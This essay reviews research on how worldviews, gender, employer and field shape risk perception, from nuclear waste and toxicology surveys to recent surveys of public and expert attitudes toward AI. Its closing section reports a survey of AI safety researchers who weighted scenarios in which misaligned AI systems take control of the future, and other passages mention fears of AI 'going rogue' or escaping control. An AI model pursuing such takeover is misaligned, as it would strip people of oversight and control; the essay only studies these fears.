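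Another experiment by Kahan and colleagues is harder to excuse in this way. They gave people a small table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. When the study was about a skin cream, fewer than half read the table correctly, and those who were good with numbers did best. When the same kind of table was about gun control and crime, liberals did well if the right answer was that gun control had worked, and conservatives did well if it was that gun control had not. Skill with numbers helped a lot when the right answer suited a person's politics and hardly at all when it did not. If that holds for experts, technical ability alone will not protect them from their group's influence. In a South Korean survey, worldviews helped explain how experts in science and technology saw risks, but not how the general public saw them.

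### Why some white men see less risk

Within the research on worldviews, studies of race and gender bear most directly on social position. Women often rate risks higher than men do. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz also compared ratings by race, and found that black men in the United States gave much the same ratings as black and white women. Most of the difference came from a small group of white men who rated risks very low. According to Brenot and colleagues, who describe that study, these men trusted institutions and authorities, disliked egalitarian ideas and did not want to give ordinary citizens a say over risks. Being white and male therefore does not seem enough on its own to explain the low ratings.

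Braman (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, reported a study of 1,800 people which confirmed that the effect of gender and race on risk perception depends on worldview. As the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* summarizes the result, white men who are both hierarchical and individualistic make up less than a sixth of the population, but they are so skeptical about certain dangers, including guns, that they lower the average level of concern for white men as a whole. The difference between white men and everyone else disappears once the analysis accounts for them.

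Kahan and colleagues explain this as a response to a threat to these men's social standing. In a hierarchical and individualistic community, men earn respect through business, industry and protecting their families. Claims that factories or guns are dangerous threaten that respect, so the men have a motive to find the evidence weak. Women in the same community earn respect through other roles, so they have less reason to reject such claims.

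The surveys cannot rule out a less psychological explanation. Men who own or manage businesses gain more than others from industry and usually live further from its waste, so their low risk ratings may accurately reflect the danger to themselves. The two explanations differ when skepticism brings no material benefit. Kahan's account predicts that a retired hierarchical individualist with no shares and no gun would still be skeptical, while the other explanation gives little reason to expect this.

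In Europe, demographic variables predict perceived risk about as well as worldviews do. In Norwich, variables such as sex, age, education and income together explained up to 28 percent of the variance for a single risk, although some of that will be chance, because there were so many variables and only 131 people. In France they explained up to 7.8 percent, slightly more than worldviews did. When Brenot and colleagues put both into the same model, worldviews still improved the prediction for 16 of the 20 risks, but together the two explained at most 10.6 percent of the variance for any risk.

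### Scouts, environmentalists and the Chamber of Commerce

Marris and colleagues criticized Dake for leaving out the forms of social organization that Douglas wrote about. They argued that a proper test has to identify the worldviews, then the types of social relations, and then show that each worldview goes with the type the theory predicts. They began such a test with a second sample of 70 people from three organizations in and around Norwich. They expected adult volunteers with the Scouts to be hierarchists, members of a radical environmental network called the Greenhouse to be egalitarians, and new entrepreneurs who had come through the Chamber of Commerce to be individualists.

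The Greenhouse fitted the theory well, with 85 percent of its members clear egalitarians. Like Friends of the Earth, it had begun partly as a breakaway, in its case from Greenpeace, which its founders thought had lost touch with the grass roots. The Scouts leaned toward hierarchy, though only 22 percent were clear hierarchists. The two groups differed significantly on 9 of the 13 risks. The Greenhouse was more worried about nuclear power, the ozone layer and cars, and the Scouts about mugging and accidents in the home.

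The entrepreneurs had no common worldview. Many were middle-aged people who had lost jobs in large organizations such as the police or the civil service, and others were young artists without work or mothers whose children were growing up. They had started businesses because they needed an occupation, and most had a grant. This counts against the idea that a person's occupation reveals their worldview. It also suggests a problem with the method, since the researchers had guessed the grid and group of each organization from its name and purpose instead of measuring them.

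Even the theory's success with the Greenhouse is weaker evidence than it seems. The network campaigned against nuclear power and road building, so people who feared these things had a reason to join. Its members were also poorer and better educated than the Scouts, and most were either under 29 or over 60. The survey cannot distinguish selection (an organization attracts people who already hold a view) from socialization (it teaches the view to those who join).

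Kahan has described an experiment that could test whether people's surroundings shape their fears. Researchers would first find a reliable way to measure the worldview of a setting, such as a nuclear plant, a university or a trading floor. They would then move people between these settings at random and see whether their fears changed. Kahan doubts that they would, and knew of nobody who had tried the experiment. The nearest practical substitute is to question the same people before and after they change employers. None of the surveys described here did this, so they mainly show a modest link between what people value and what they fear, which is strongest where politics is already involved.

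## Scientists and their employers: nuclear waste and toxic chemicals

Most of the surveys described so far were of the general public, but specialists write most AI threat models. Their training might free them from the influence of their social position, because they know the evidence and have colleagues who will correct their mistakes. This can be checked for nuclear waste and toxic chemicals, because researchers in both fields have asked scientists with different kinds of employers the same questions.

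### Nuclear waste

Around 1990, researchers at the University of New Mexico surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear sites and long political fights over them. Of the 1,513 scientists they contacted, 1,011 replied. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey et al., 1991) reports that 25 percent of the respondents thought permanent storage of nuclear waste posed "extreme risk" or "a lot of risk", compared with 56 percent of the public in the two states and 69 percent of Sierra Club members.

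The scientists' views also differed by field. *Politics and scientific expertise*, a 1993 article by Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith, compares the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently the same people. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people without their consent.

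Whatever their field, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw more nuclear risk than those who worked as business consultants or for federal organizations or private research laboratories. Even small differences can be statistically significant in so large a sample, so these results are better evidence of the direction of the differences than of their size.

Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Paul Slovic later studied gender, again among scientists in Colorado and New Mexico, and found in *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997) that men saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than women did. This gap was not due to women having less scientific training, which is one possible explanation for the gender gap among the public that Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) traced largely to white men. The effects of gender and field added up, so a female biologist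 would typically see more risk than either a male biologist or a female physicist.

### Toxicologists and animal tests

Toxicologists can rarely test a suspected poison on people, so they rely heavily on animal studies and have to judge what the results mean for humans. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic asked 170 members of the Society of Toxicology, an American professional body, whether they agreed that evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes us "reasonably sure" it will cause cancer in humans. Only 22 percent of toxicologists in industry agreed, compared with about half of those in universities and government.

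*Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) repeated the question with 150 Canadian toxicologists in 1993, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) repeated it with 312 British toxicologists. For *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, Lynn (1986) had already asked a similar question in face-to-face interviews with 136 American occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, who monitor workplaces for health hazards.

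| Share who agreed that cancer in animals indicates a risk to humans | Industry | University | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynn, United States | 27% | 52% | 69% |
| Kraus and colleagues, United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Slovic and colleagues, Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Slovic and colleagues, Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Industry scientists were the least willing to agree in all four surveys. Given the number of people in each group, the gap between industry and university scientists has a standard error of about 10 percentage points in Canada and 7 in Britain, so either gap alone could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to produce the same ordering four times.

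Working for government had no consistent effect on how scientists saw risk. Federal scientists saw less nuclear risk than university scientists, but government toxicologists mostly sided with the academics, and the government scientists in Lynn's study were the most cautious of all. This is probably because the federal government runs nuclear laboratories but mainly regulates other people's chemicals. Douglas and Wildavsky placed big government and big business together at the complacent center of society, which fits the nuclear results but not the chemical ones.

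According to a shorter account by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, the American industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than other toxicologists that animal tests in general predict effects on humans, but less confident than the others when a test pointed to cancer. There is a respectable argument for this pattern, even though it looks like a refusal to accept unwelcome evidence. Laboratories give animals much higher doses than people usually encounter, and 86 percent of the British toxicologists thought that cancer tests overestimate human risk because some effects occur only at high doses. If they are right, a test that finds cancer may be weak evidence about the risk from ordinary exposure, although a test that finds none is still reassuring.

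This argument influenced toxicologists outside industry too. In Canada, agreement among academics and government employees was 12 or 13 points lower when the question mentioned evidence of cancer than when it asked about animal tests in general. Among industry toxicologists, it was 26 points lower. The argument about doses may explain why agreement fell in all three groups, but it doesn't explain why it fell twice as much in industry.

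### Worldviews among scientists

The Canadian survey also included a few statements about worldviews. Toxicologists who thought that more equal treatment would solve some of the country's problems gave higher risk ratings across 38 hazards. The correlation was 0.20, or 4 percent of the variance, which is similar to the results for the European public. The survey also covered general attitudes to chemicals and regulation. All these opinions were related to perceived risk in much the same way among toxicologists as among the Canadian public, so scientific training had apparently not removed the link.

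A later survey separated scientists' beliefs about a danger from their advice on what to do about it. *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) compared 872 staff at four US Department of Energy national laboratories with 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an organization that has long criticized nuclear programs. Everyone in both groups had at least a master's degree. One of the laboratories, Sandia, paid for the data collection. The working paper became *Reconciling Scientists' Beliefs about Radiation Risks and Social Norms* (2007).

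The researchers showed respondents three possible curves for how small doses of radiation affect the risk of cancer, and asked which was most likely. In the threshold model, doses below a certain level do almost no harm. In the linear model, harm is proportional to dose, so no dose is completely safe. In the supralinear model, small doses do more harm than the linear model predicts. Seventy percent of the laboratory scientists thought the threshold model was most likely, compared with 48 percent of the Union's members.

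They then asked which model regulators should assume. Excluding people who did not know, about half of each group chose a more cautious model than the one they thought was true, and fewer than 1 percent chose a less cautious one. Among people who believed in a threshold, egalitarians were more likely to want regulators to assume the supralinear model, while those who were willing to let society impose risks on individuals, or who wanted experts to make the decisions, were less likely to.

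A statistical model that included values, age, gender and field accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in how far these people shifted toward caution. Once Barke and colleagues had adjusted for these factors, whether someone belonged to the laboratories or to the Union made no detectable difference. The laboratories could still have had an influence, because if years at a laboratory make people less egalitarian, adjusting for egalitarianism will hide part of the laboratory's effect.

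The most popular answer may also have been wrong. In 2005 a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the evidence on low doses and concluded that it had strengthened the case for the linear model, which only 12 percent of the laboratory scientists had thought most likely.

### Five ways to explain a gap

Suppose that 30 percent of industry toxicologists and 50 percent of university toxicologists think that cancer in rats predicts cancer in people. At least five processes could produce this gap, and several may operate together.

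Selection would produce this difference between company and university scientists if companies attracted or hired people who already doubted animal tests. Researchers could test this by questioning students before their first job and following them. If only 30 percent of those who later joined companies had trusted the tests as students, compared with 50 percent of those who stayed in universities, selection alone would be enough to explain the difference. Lynn's interviews contain a hint of selection. Among scientists who believed that carcinogens have a safe threshold, 63 percent had voted for Ronald Reagan in 1980, compared with 30 percent of those who did not believe this. Many people form their political views before they choose an employer. But a job can also change how someone votes, and Lynn asked about everything in a single interview, so the interviews can't show which came first.

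Socialization would produce the gap if new employees learned from their colleagues to doubt the tests. Comparing new staff with people who have been at the company for 20 years can mislead, because dissenters may leave. Suppose a company hires 100 toxicologists, of whom 50 trust the tests. If 29 of those 50 resign and everyone else stays, 21 of the remaining 71, or about 30 percent, trust the tests, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers would need to question the same people before and after they join, including those who later leave.

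Financial interest is a third possibility, since toxicologists' jobs may depend on the products they assess. To show how large the sums can be, Barke and colleagues cite a government estimate that the cost of the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository would rise from $35 billion to over $1 trillion if the permitted dose fell from 100 millirem a year to less than 10. Financial interest, like socialization, starts to affect people after they are hired, so tracking them as they enter their jobs will not separate the two effects. Researchers would have to compare people who have the same colleagues but different financial stakes.

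The Canadian survey gave toxicologists the results of animal tests on bromoethane, an industrial chemical, but called it "Chemical B". A future survey could test for the effect of financial interest by giving a random half of the respondents the real name. If the name made toxicologists more lenient only when their own employer sold the chemical, financial interest would be the most likely cause.

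Money does not easily explain why women see more nuclear risk than men in the same field, or why egalitarian toxicologists see more danger than other toxicologists. Lynn's industry scientists also did not oppose every costly precaution, since 89 percent supported efforts to reduce cancer risks even if prices rose. But that was easy to say in an interview, and their own products were not at issue.

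Scientists may also disagree because they have different information. Canadian toxicologists in industry had more experience with product testing and human subjects, while academics had worked more with animals and cell cultures. If this explains the gap in their views, the gap should shrink when everyone studies the same evidence, or when researchers compare people with equal knowledge. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues asked respondents three questions about radiation. In every group, including the scientists, those who got more answers right saw less risk in nuclear waste. But people who already like nuclear technology may be keener to learn about it, as individualists and hierarchists seem to have been with nanotechnology.

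The Canadian toxicologists disagreed even though they all saw the same summary of four animal studies of Chemical B. Only eight people classified all four studies as a government panel had. The toxicologists brought different experience to the summary, so different information could still explain their disagreement, but the exercise makes it unlikely that sharing documents would be enough to produce agreement.

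Finally, scientists may define the question differently. "Reasonably sure" might mean 60 percent sure to one toxicologist and 95 percent to another. *Science, Values, & Risk* points out that even deaths can be counted in many ways. For example, if a factory cuts its workforce from 1,000 to 500 and its yearly deaths fall from four to three, a manager can report that deaths are down by a quarter, and a union can reply that each worker's risk has risen by half. Slovic's 1999 article *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* calls defining risk "an exercise in power" because the definition affects which option looks best.

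Researchers can test whether different definitions explain the gap by asking a precise factual question. If the gap disappears, the two sides had only been answering different questions. Barke and colleagues came close to this test with their three curves, and a 22-point gap between the laboratories and the Union remained. Different definitions are therefore unlikely to fully explain the dispute over radiation, but they could still explain much of the gap among toxicologists, who were asked a vaguer question.

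The surveys also rule out a few simpler explanations. Field of research does not account for the differences between employers in the nuclear survey. In Lynn's interviews, the gap remained after controls for age, region, religion and family background. In Britain, women made up 38 percent of academic toxicologists and 23 percent of those in industry, and they were more likely than men to think that cancer in animals indicates a risk to humans. But even if women agreed 20 percentage points more often than men, the difference in the share of women would explain only 3 points of the 10-point gap between universities and industry.

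None of these surveys can separate the effects of selection, socialization and financial interest, because each questioned people once, after they had chosen their employer. Barke and colleagues expected all three to play some part. Selection is surely important in the Union of Concerned Scientists, which people join because they share its concerns, but this does not show how much it matters in a laboratory or a chemical company.

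### Two lessons for AI

Experts in the discipline that builds a technology tend to see less risk in it than other people do. The comparison between physical and life scientists is better evidence for this than the comparison between toxicologists and the public, because Canadian toxicologists rated nearly every hazard lower than the public did, including many that had nothing to do with chemicals. The tendency has exceptions, so it is not simply loyalty to whatever a field produces. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that most radiation experts see less risk than the public does in nuclear power and nuclear waste, but more in medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas.

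It is also unclear which specialists should count as the experts. Physicists and engineers know how a reactor works, but life scientists know more about what radiation does to a body. Similarly, a computer scientist may understand an AI system best, while a virologist or an economist better understands what it could damage. If AI researchers worry less than outsiders about some threat, their knowledge of the technology is a reason to listen to them, but it does not prove them right.

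The other lesson is that a survey taken at one moment cannot show that an employer caused a belief. If researchers at AI companies fear rogue agents more than university researchers do, the companies may have hired people with that fear or taught it to them, or the fear may serve the companies' interests. Their staff may also have seen experiments that outsiders have not, or may mean something different by "rogue". A larger sample would measure the gap more precisely but would not explain it.

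## Cultural values and AI attitudes among the public and technology workers

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) applies cultural theory to AI using two online surveys from April and May 2021. One covered 3,524 US adults. The other covered 425 students who had just finished a graduate AI course in Georgia Tech's online master's program. While studying, about 64 percent of these students worked in computing but not in AI, and 12 percent worked directly on AI, so the sample represents the wider technology workforce better than it represents AI researchers.

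Participants responded to four statements on each of four "cultural values". The statements on individualism and egalitarianism came from Kahan's scales. Those on general risk aversion were about everyday lifestyle risks, and those on techno-skepticism were about new technologies and the motives behind them. The researchers asked about values before mentioning AI, so that opinions about AI would not influence the answers. They then briefly defined AI and asked five questions: whether it would benefit the participant, whether it would benefit society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government".

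### How much the values explain

The team analyzed the public's answers with a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions estimated together. Researchers specify the influences they assume between variables, and software finds the strengths that best reproduce the correlations in the data. Here, the team assumed that demographic characteristics and values influence all five opinions about AI, and that perceived benefit also influences support for use, management and regulation. The model treated each value as a hidden trait that four answers measure imperfectly. This corrects for some measurement error, so R² is higher than it would be with raw scores.

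The software cannot determine the direction of causation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that values shape opinions about AI, rather than the reverse, because few people had thought enough about AI for it to change their values. That assumption was reasonable in 2021 but would be harder to defend now, when some people may have become skeptical of technology because of AI.

To see how much the values mattered, the team removed every arrow from values to opinions about AI and fitted the model again.

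| Opinion about AI | R², full model | R², no arrows from values |
|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 0.274 | 0.134 |
| It will benefit society | 0.262 | 0.110 |
| It should be used | 0.470 | 0.461 |
| It should be carefully managed | 0.235 | 0.090 |
| The government should regulate it | 0.201 | 0.084 |

Without the values, the model explained less than half as much variance for four of the five opinions. The reduced model still included age, gender, education, income and a liberal-to-conservative scale, so the values explained variance that demographics and a simple measure of politics did not.

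The R² for support for use fell only slightly, because perceived benefit still predicted support. Suppose individualists expect more benefit from AI, and people who expect benefit want AI to be used. If perceived benefit and support for use correlate at 0.68, perceived benefit alone explains 0.68², or about 46 percent, of the variance in support. Without the arrows from individualism, the model no longer explains why some people expect more benefit, but perceived benefit predicts support as well as before. The small drop therefore does not show that values are irrelevant to support for use. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues estimated that about half of the effect of values and demographics on support passed through perceived benefit. They also advised caution about this R², because the model fitted support for use less well than the other opinions.

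These figures depend on which arrows the researchers include in the model. When they removed the arrows from perceived benefit to support, the R² for support for use rose from 0.470 to 0.774. In an ordinary regression, removing a predictor cannot raise R². It probably rose here because answers about benefit and use were strongly correlated, and the reduced model could reproduce that correlation only by overstating the effects of values and demographics.

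### A value that is almost an opinion about AI

Including the four values raised the explained variance in perceived personal benefit by 14 percentage points, far more than the 3 percent that worldviews explained on average in France. Much of the difference is probably due to the choice of values, which included techno-skepticism. Its statements include "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" and "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies", which overlap with the opinions they are meant to predict, as some of Dake's egalitarian items did. Because the team removed all four values at once, the comparison doesn't show how much individualism and egalitarianism contribute without techno-skepticism.

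The techno-skepticism scale also mixes different threats. People who agree that technology is unmanageable are worried about control, which is close to a rogue-agent threat. People who agree that new technologies are more about profits than better lives are making a structural complaint. Two people with quite different threat models can therefore get the same score. The same is true of the questions about AI, because a person who fears an AI takeover and a person who fears monopoly may both oppose its use and want it regulated. The surveys can therefore link values to enthusiasm for AI, but they do not directly test Douglas and Wildavsky's claim, which was about which dangers people select.

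The team came closer to testing that claim when they asked about six applications, including medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, predictive policing and autonomous weapons. For each, participants first read a sentence or two on its benefits and dangers. Conservatives supported AI less than liberals did in general, but more for predicting crime and for weapons. Cultural theory would predict this exception among hierarchists, since police forces and armies are hierarchies that keep order. But conservatism is only a rough substitute for a hierarchical worldview, which the team did not measure separately.

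### Egalitarians who support AI

Individualists viewed AI more favorably than other people did, as the theory predicts, but so did egalitarians. Earlier research had usually linked egalitarianism to suspicion of technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that the public may see automated systems as a check on unfair hierarchies. For example, a person who has met prejudiced loan officers might prefer to have software make the decision. They add that AI developers increasingly see bias in such systems as a serious problem.

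Another possible explanation is that the statistical model compares egalitarians with other people who have the same level of techno-skepticism. According to the theory, egalitarians should fear AI because they distrust the organizations that build new technology. The techno-skepticism scale measures much of that distrust, so holding techno-skepticism constant may remove the main reason egalitarians would have to oppose AI and leave only their reasons to like it.

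The wording of the questionnaire may also have contributed. A short version of Kahan's scales, with statements worded in both directions, proved unreliable in pilot surveys, so the team kept only statements that favor individualism or egalitarianism. People who tend to agree with any statement would then score high on both scales, and might also agree that AI should be used. Oddly, risk aversion also predicted more support for AI. The negative correlation between individualism and egalitarianism was much stronger among the students than among the public, and most of this difference disappeared when the team excluded inattentive respondents. But the other results changed little, so careless answers cannot be the whole explanation.

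The two samples differed most strikingly on autonomous weapons. Egalitarianism predicted more support for them among the public and less among the students. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suspect that campaigns against such weapons had reached technology workers but not the public, who may have noticed mainly the promise of putting fewer soldiers in danger.

In 2021 the team's definition of AI gave examples such as spam filters, skin cancer diagnosis and shopping predictions. Little in that list would make an egalitarian think of a few very powerful companies. The same questions might get different answers today.

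### Technology workers and their interests

The students thought much better of AI than the public did. On five-point scales, they rated its benefit to society 0.82 points higher and their support for using it 1.17 points higher. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found mixed evidence that people who earn their living from technology persuade themselves that it does good. The students saw more social benefit than the public did in two applications with large commercial prospects, self-driving cars (by 1.29 points) and the automation of labor (by 0.76). But they saw slightly less benefit (by 0.16 points) in systems that recommend news and products, though the industry also has a large stake in them.

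The exception is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few large platforms earn most of the money from recommendations and few of the students can have worked on them. A better argument against the self-interest explanation is that the students supported government regulation as much as the public did, and supported careful management somewhat more.

The team suspects that the students' backgrounds explain their enthusiasm. They were younger, richer, better educated, less skeptical of technology and more often male, and most of these traits predicted support for AI among the public. But there were too few students to fit the full model to their data, so it is unclear whether their backgrounds explain the whole gap. A direct test would match each student with a member of the public who has similar traits and values but works in another field.

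*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports an even wider gap between insiders and the public. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 people who had published or spoken at AI conferences. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Only 12 percent of the experts Pew tried to reach took part, and two thirds of the participating experts worked at universities.

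Experts' views differed most by employer when they were asked about companies. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those in private companies. The gap was much smaller, at 56 to 48 percent, on the government's ability to regulate AI. The division is similar to the one among toxicologists, and the same explanations apply, including selection and self-interest. People who distrust AI companies have a reason to fear the companies as well as their systems, so the division also concerns who deserves blame, which cultural theory treats as the main question.

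Insiders are not always less worried about harm than the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, with US adults. Ninety-one percent of staff and 39 percent of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would by then be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

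In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. It adds that the researchers thought the groups differed in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labor market. In the formula R = P × M, the two groups disagree about P, how likely very capable AI is, but seem to agree about M, what it would do to jobs.

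Experience, selection and Anthropic's financial interest in rapid progress are all plausible reasons for the gap. The staff's experience differs from the public's because they use AI intensively and some see new models before release. Their expectations imply high unemployment if the shared link between automation and unemployment holds, whereas a simple account based on self-interest would predict that they play down the threat to jobs.

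### People whose work AI can do

Who fears losing work to AI seems to have changed as AI's abilities changed. In the 2021 surveys, people with more education and with analytical jobs saw more benefit in AI's effect on labor. Manual workers did too, perhaps because many Americans expected automation to affect other people's jobs. By late 2025, AI had become much better at office work. In a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans that November and December, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 percentage points more worried about job loss than those who had not gone beyond high school (Anthropic, 2026). The questions were not identical across the surveys, but the shift fits the ordinary explanation that people fear AI that can do work like theirs. Cultural theory explains the shift less easily, because there is no obvious reason for educated people's worldviews to have changed so quickly.

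The relationship between AI use and worry about job loss is harder to interpret. In the same survey, 54 percent of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of those who did not use AI at all. But Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that, among Claude users, those whose work AI had sped up most were more concerned about losing their jobs, as were people in occupations more exposed to AI. Perhaps people who like technology adopt AI early, which lowers the average level of worry among users, while those who see it do their own tasks very quickly worry that it will replace them. If so, a comparison between users and non-users would mainly reflect who chooses to use AI, rather than how using it affects their views.

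### Women, men and political parties

Gender predicts attitudes to AI more reliably than most other characteristics, and the gap between men and women is wider among experts than among the public. In Pew's surveys, 63 percent of male experts and 36 percent of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women among the public.

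Part of this contrast arises because a gap in percentages can't be large when hardly anyone is optimistic. Odds give a fairer comparison. The odds of optimism were about 3.0 times as high for men as for women among experts, and 2.1 times as high among the public. The gap is still larger among experts by this measure, but the difference is less dramatic. Expertise does not remove the gap, as was also the case among the scientists who judged nuclear risk.

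McClain and colleagues found that female experts were far more concerned than male experts about bias, misuse of personal data and inaccurate information, but about equally concerned about job loss and impersonation. This pattern fits the idea that people select which dangers to worry about better than a general difference in anxiety would. It may have a practical basis, since only 27 percent of female experts thought that AI designers take women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50 percent of male experts. The experts' fields may also explain some of the difference, because Pew drew them from conferences on subjects as different as computer hardware, finance and ethics, and women may have been more common at some than at others.

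Differences between American political parties are small by comparison. In YouGov's survey for Anthropic, 67 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans worried about job loss. Seventy-nine percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. In 2024, Pew found that 64 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans feared that regulation would not go far enough. The parties differed more over whether the government could regulate AI effectively, with 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats lacking confidence. Part of that gap may have arisen because the president was then a Democrat.

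Worldviews have predicted fears best on issues that already divided people politically, and AI had not become one by the end of 2025. Worldviews overlap heavily with party in the United States, so if fears of AI closely followed worldviews even without politicians' influence, party differences should be larger than these.

Cultural differences were also modest in the one comparison of countries available here. For *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, Rahman, Babiker and colleagues surveyed 316 people in the United Kingdom and 323 in the Arab states of the Gulf in late 2023. In both places, people who saw more risk in an AI system had more ethical concerns about it. All the participants were already somewhat familiar with AI, which may have made the two groups more alike.

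### Rival fears, or more and less worry?

If the public held rival threat models, some people would fear job loss but not criminals who use AI, and others would fear the reverse. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, looked for such groups in the answers of 5,255 people from Pew's 2024 survey. They used latent class analysis, which assumes that a population contains a few hidden groups, each with a typical pattern of answers, and finds the groups that best fit the data. Their nine questions covered six concerns (bias, impersonation, misuse of personal data, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job loss), general feelings about AI, trust in AI, and regulation. They settled on four groups.

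| Group | Share of US adults | Typical level of concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, often "not too" or "not at all" concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned |

Rafe and colleagues' results suggest that these four groups lie on a single scale from low to high concern, although the researchers conclude that the groups differ in kind. Three are defined by people who gave much the same answer to all six concerns, the fourth leans toward the bottom of the scale, and none feared one set of dangers while dismissing another.

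The method can also create groups where none exist. A program that had to sort people into groups by height would find short, medium and tall people, and adding more groups would usually describe their heights better. In this study, the statistical fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most the team tried. The team chose four because the gains were shrinking and a fifth group would have been tiny.

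The best evidence for a difference in kind comes from responses to a question about whether AI drives better than humans. Moderate Skeptics had the least faith in AI drivers, although they were less worried about AI than the two larger groups. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to distrust. But only 46 percent of Moderate Skeptics distrusted AI to make important decisions, compared with 68 percent of Concerned Pragmatists and 79 percent of the Extreme Alarm group, so distrust cannot explain why the Skeptics stood out.

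The people most worried about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and drivers' use of cellphones as worse problems in their communities. Rafe and colleagues take this as support for cultural theory, in which a worldview shapes fears across many areas. But the theory says that groups select some dangers and neglect others. People who are more worried about both chatbots and drunk drivers look more like the respondents in Sjöberg's study who gave high ratings to everything. The team did not measure worldviews, and demographics and politics together predicted very little of group membership (a pseudo-R² of 0.025, though pseudo-R² tends to be lower than ordinary R²). Gender was the strongest predictor of membership in the least worried group. Men had about twice women's odds of belonging to it rather than to the Concerned Pragmatists.

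Party and ideology had opposite effects. Being a Republican multiplied the odds of being extremely alarmed rather than a Concerned Pragmatist by 1.20, while each step toward conservatism on a five-point scale multiplied them by 0.90. These effects nearly cancel out for a Republican two steps more conservative than a Democrat, with a combined factor of 1.20 × 0.90², or about 0.97.

The public might still divide over dangers that Rafe and colleagues did not ask about, such as AI systems escaping control or companies gaining too much power. Anthropic asked Americans about 20 possible harms, and they named criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". These results show which threats are most widely feared, but not whether the same people fear each of them. As with Sjöberg's ratings, adjusting for each person's average level of worry could show whether one group is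 especially worried about surveillance and another about rogue AI.

Even a stated fear of losing control can be ambiguous. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Robert Wiblin in a September 2025 interview that the public fears AI will weaken basic human abilities and cannot be controlled. In Pew's 2024 survey, 59 percent of adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. That is a complaint about the institutions that adopt AI, and people could have it even if AI systems always followed instructions.

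Experiments also count against the common complaint that talk of an AI takeover distracts the public from harms that already exist. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than catastrophic risks throughout. Years of coverage might have different effects from a few headlines.

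Claude users interviewed for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* tended to feel both hope and alarm rather than divide into hopeful and alarmed camps. Members of the public can also hold many fears at once because they don't have to choose among them. Researchers have to decide which danger to devote their careers to, and legislators have limited time for hearings and bills, so rival threat models may appear among professionals even if the public has none.

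## What AI researchers fear, by occupation and field

In 2021 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance how an AI catastrophe would most likely happen. Of the 135 they invited, 75 answered. Respondents had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's potential, and divide 100 percent among five scenarios and a sixth option for everything else. In three of the scenarios, AI systems with the wrong goals took control of the future. The other two were war and deliberate misuse.

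The five scenarios had similar median shares, between 10 and 12.5 percent, while "other scenarios" had a median of 20 percent. Adding up each person's shares for the three scenarios about systems with the wrong goals gives a median total of 50 percent. This is the survey's closest measure of rogue-agent threats, but it may be too high because one of the three scenarios, in which many systems pursue easily measured targets and people slowly lose their influence, could equally count as a structural threat.

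Respondents disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more, and 77 percent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 percent or less. The mean absolute deviation, the average distance between a person's answer and the average answer, ranged from 9 to 18 percentage points. It would have been zero if everyone had agreed, and about 28 if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

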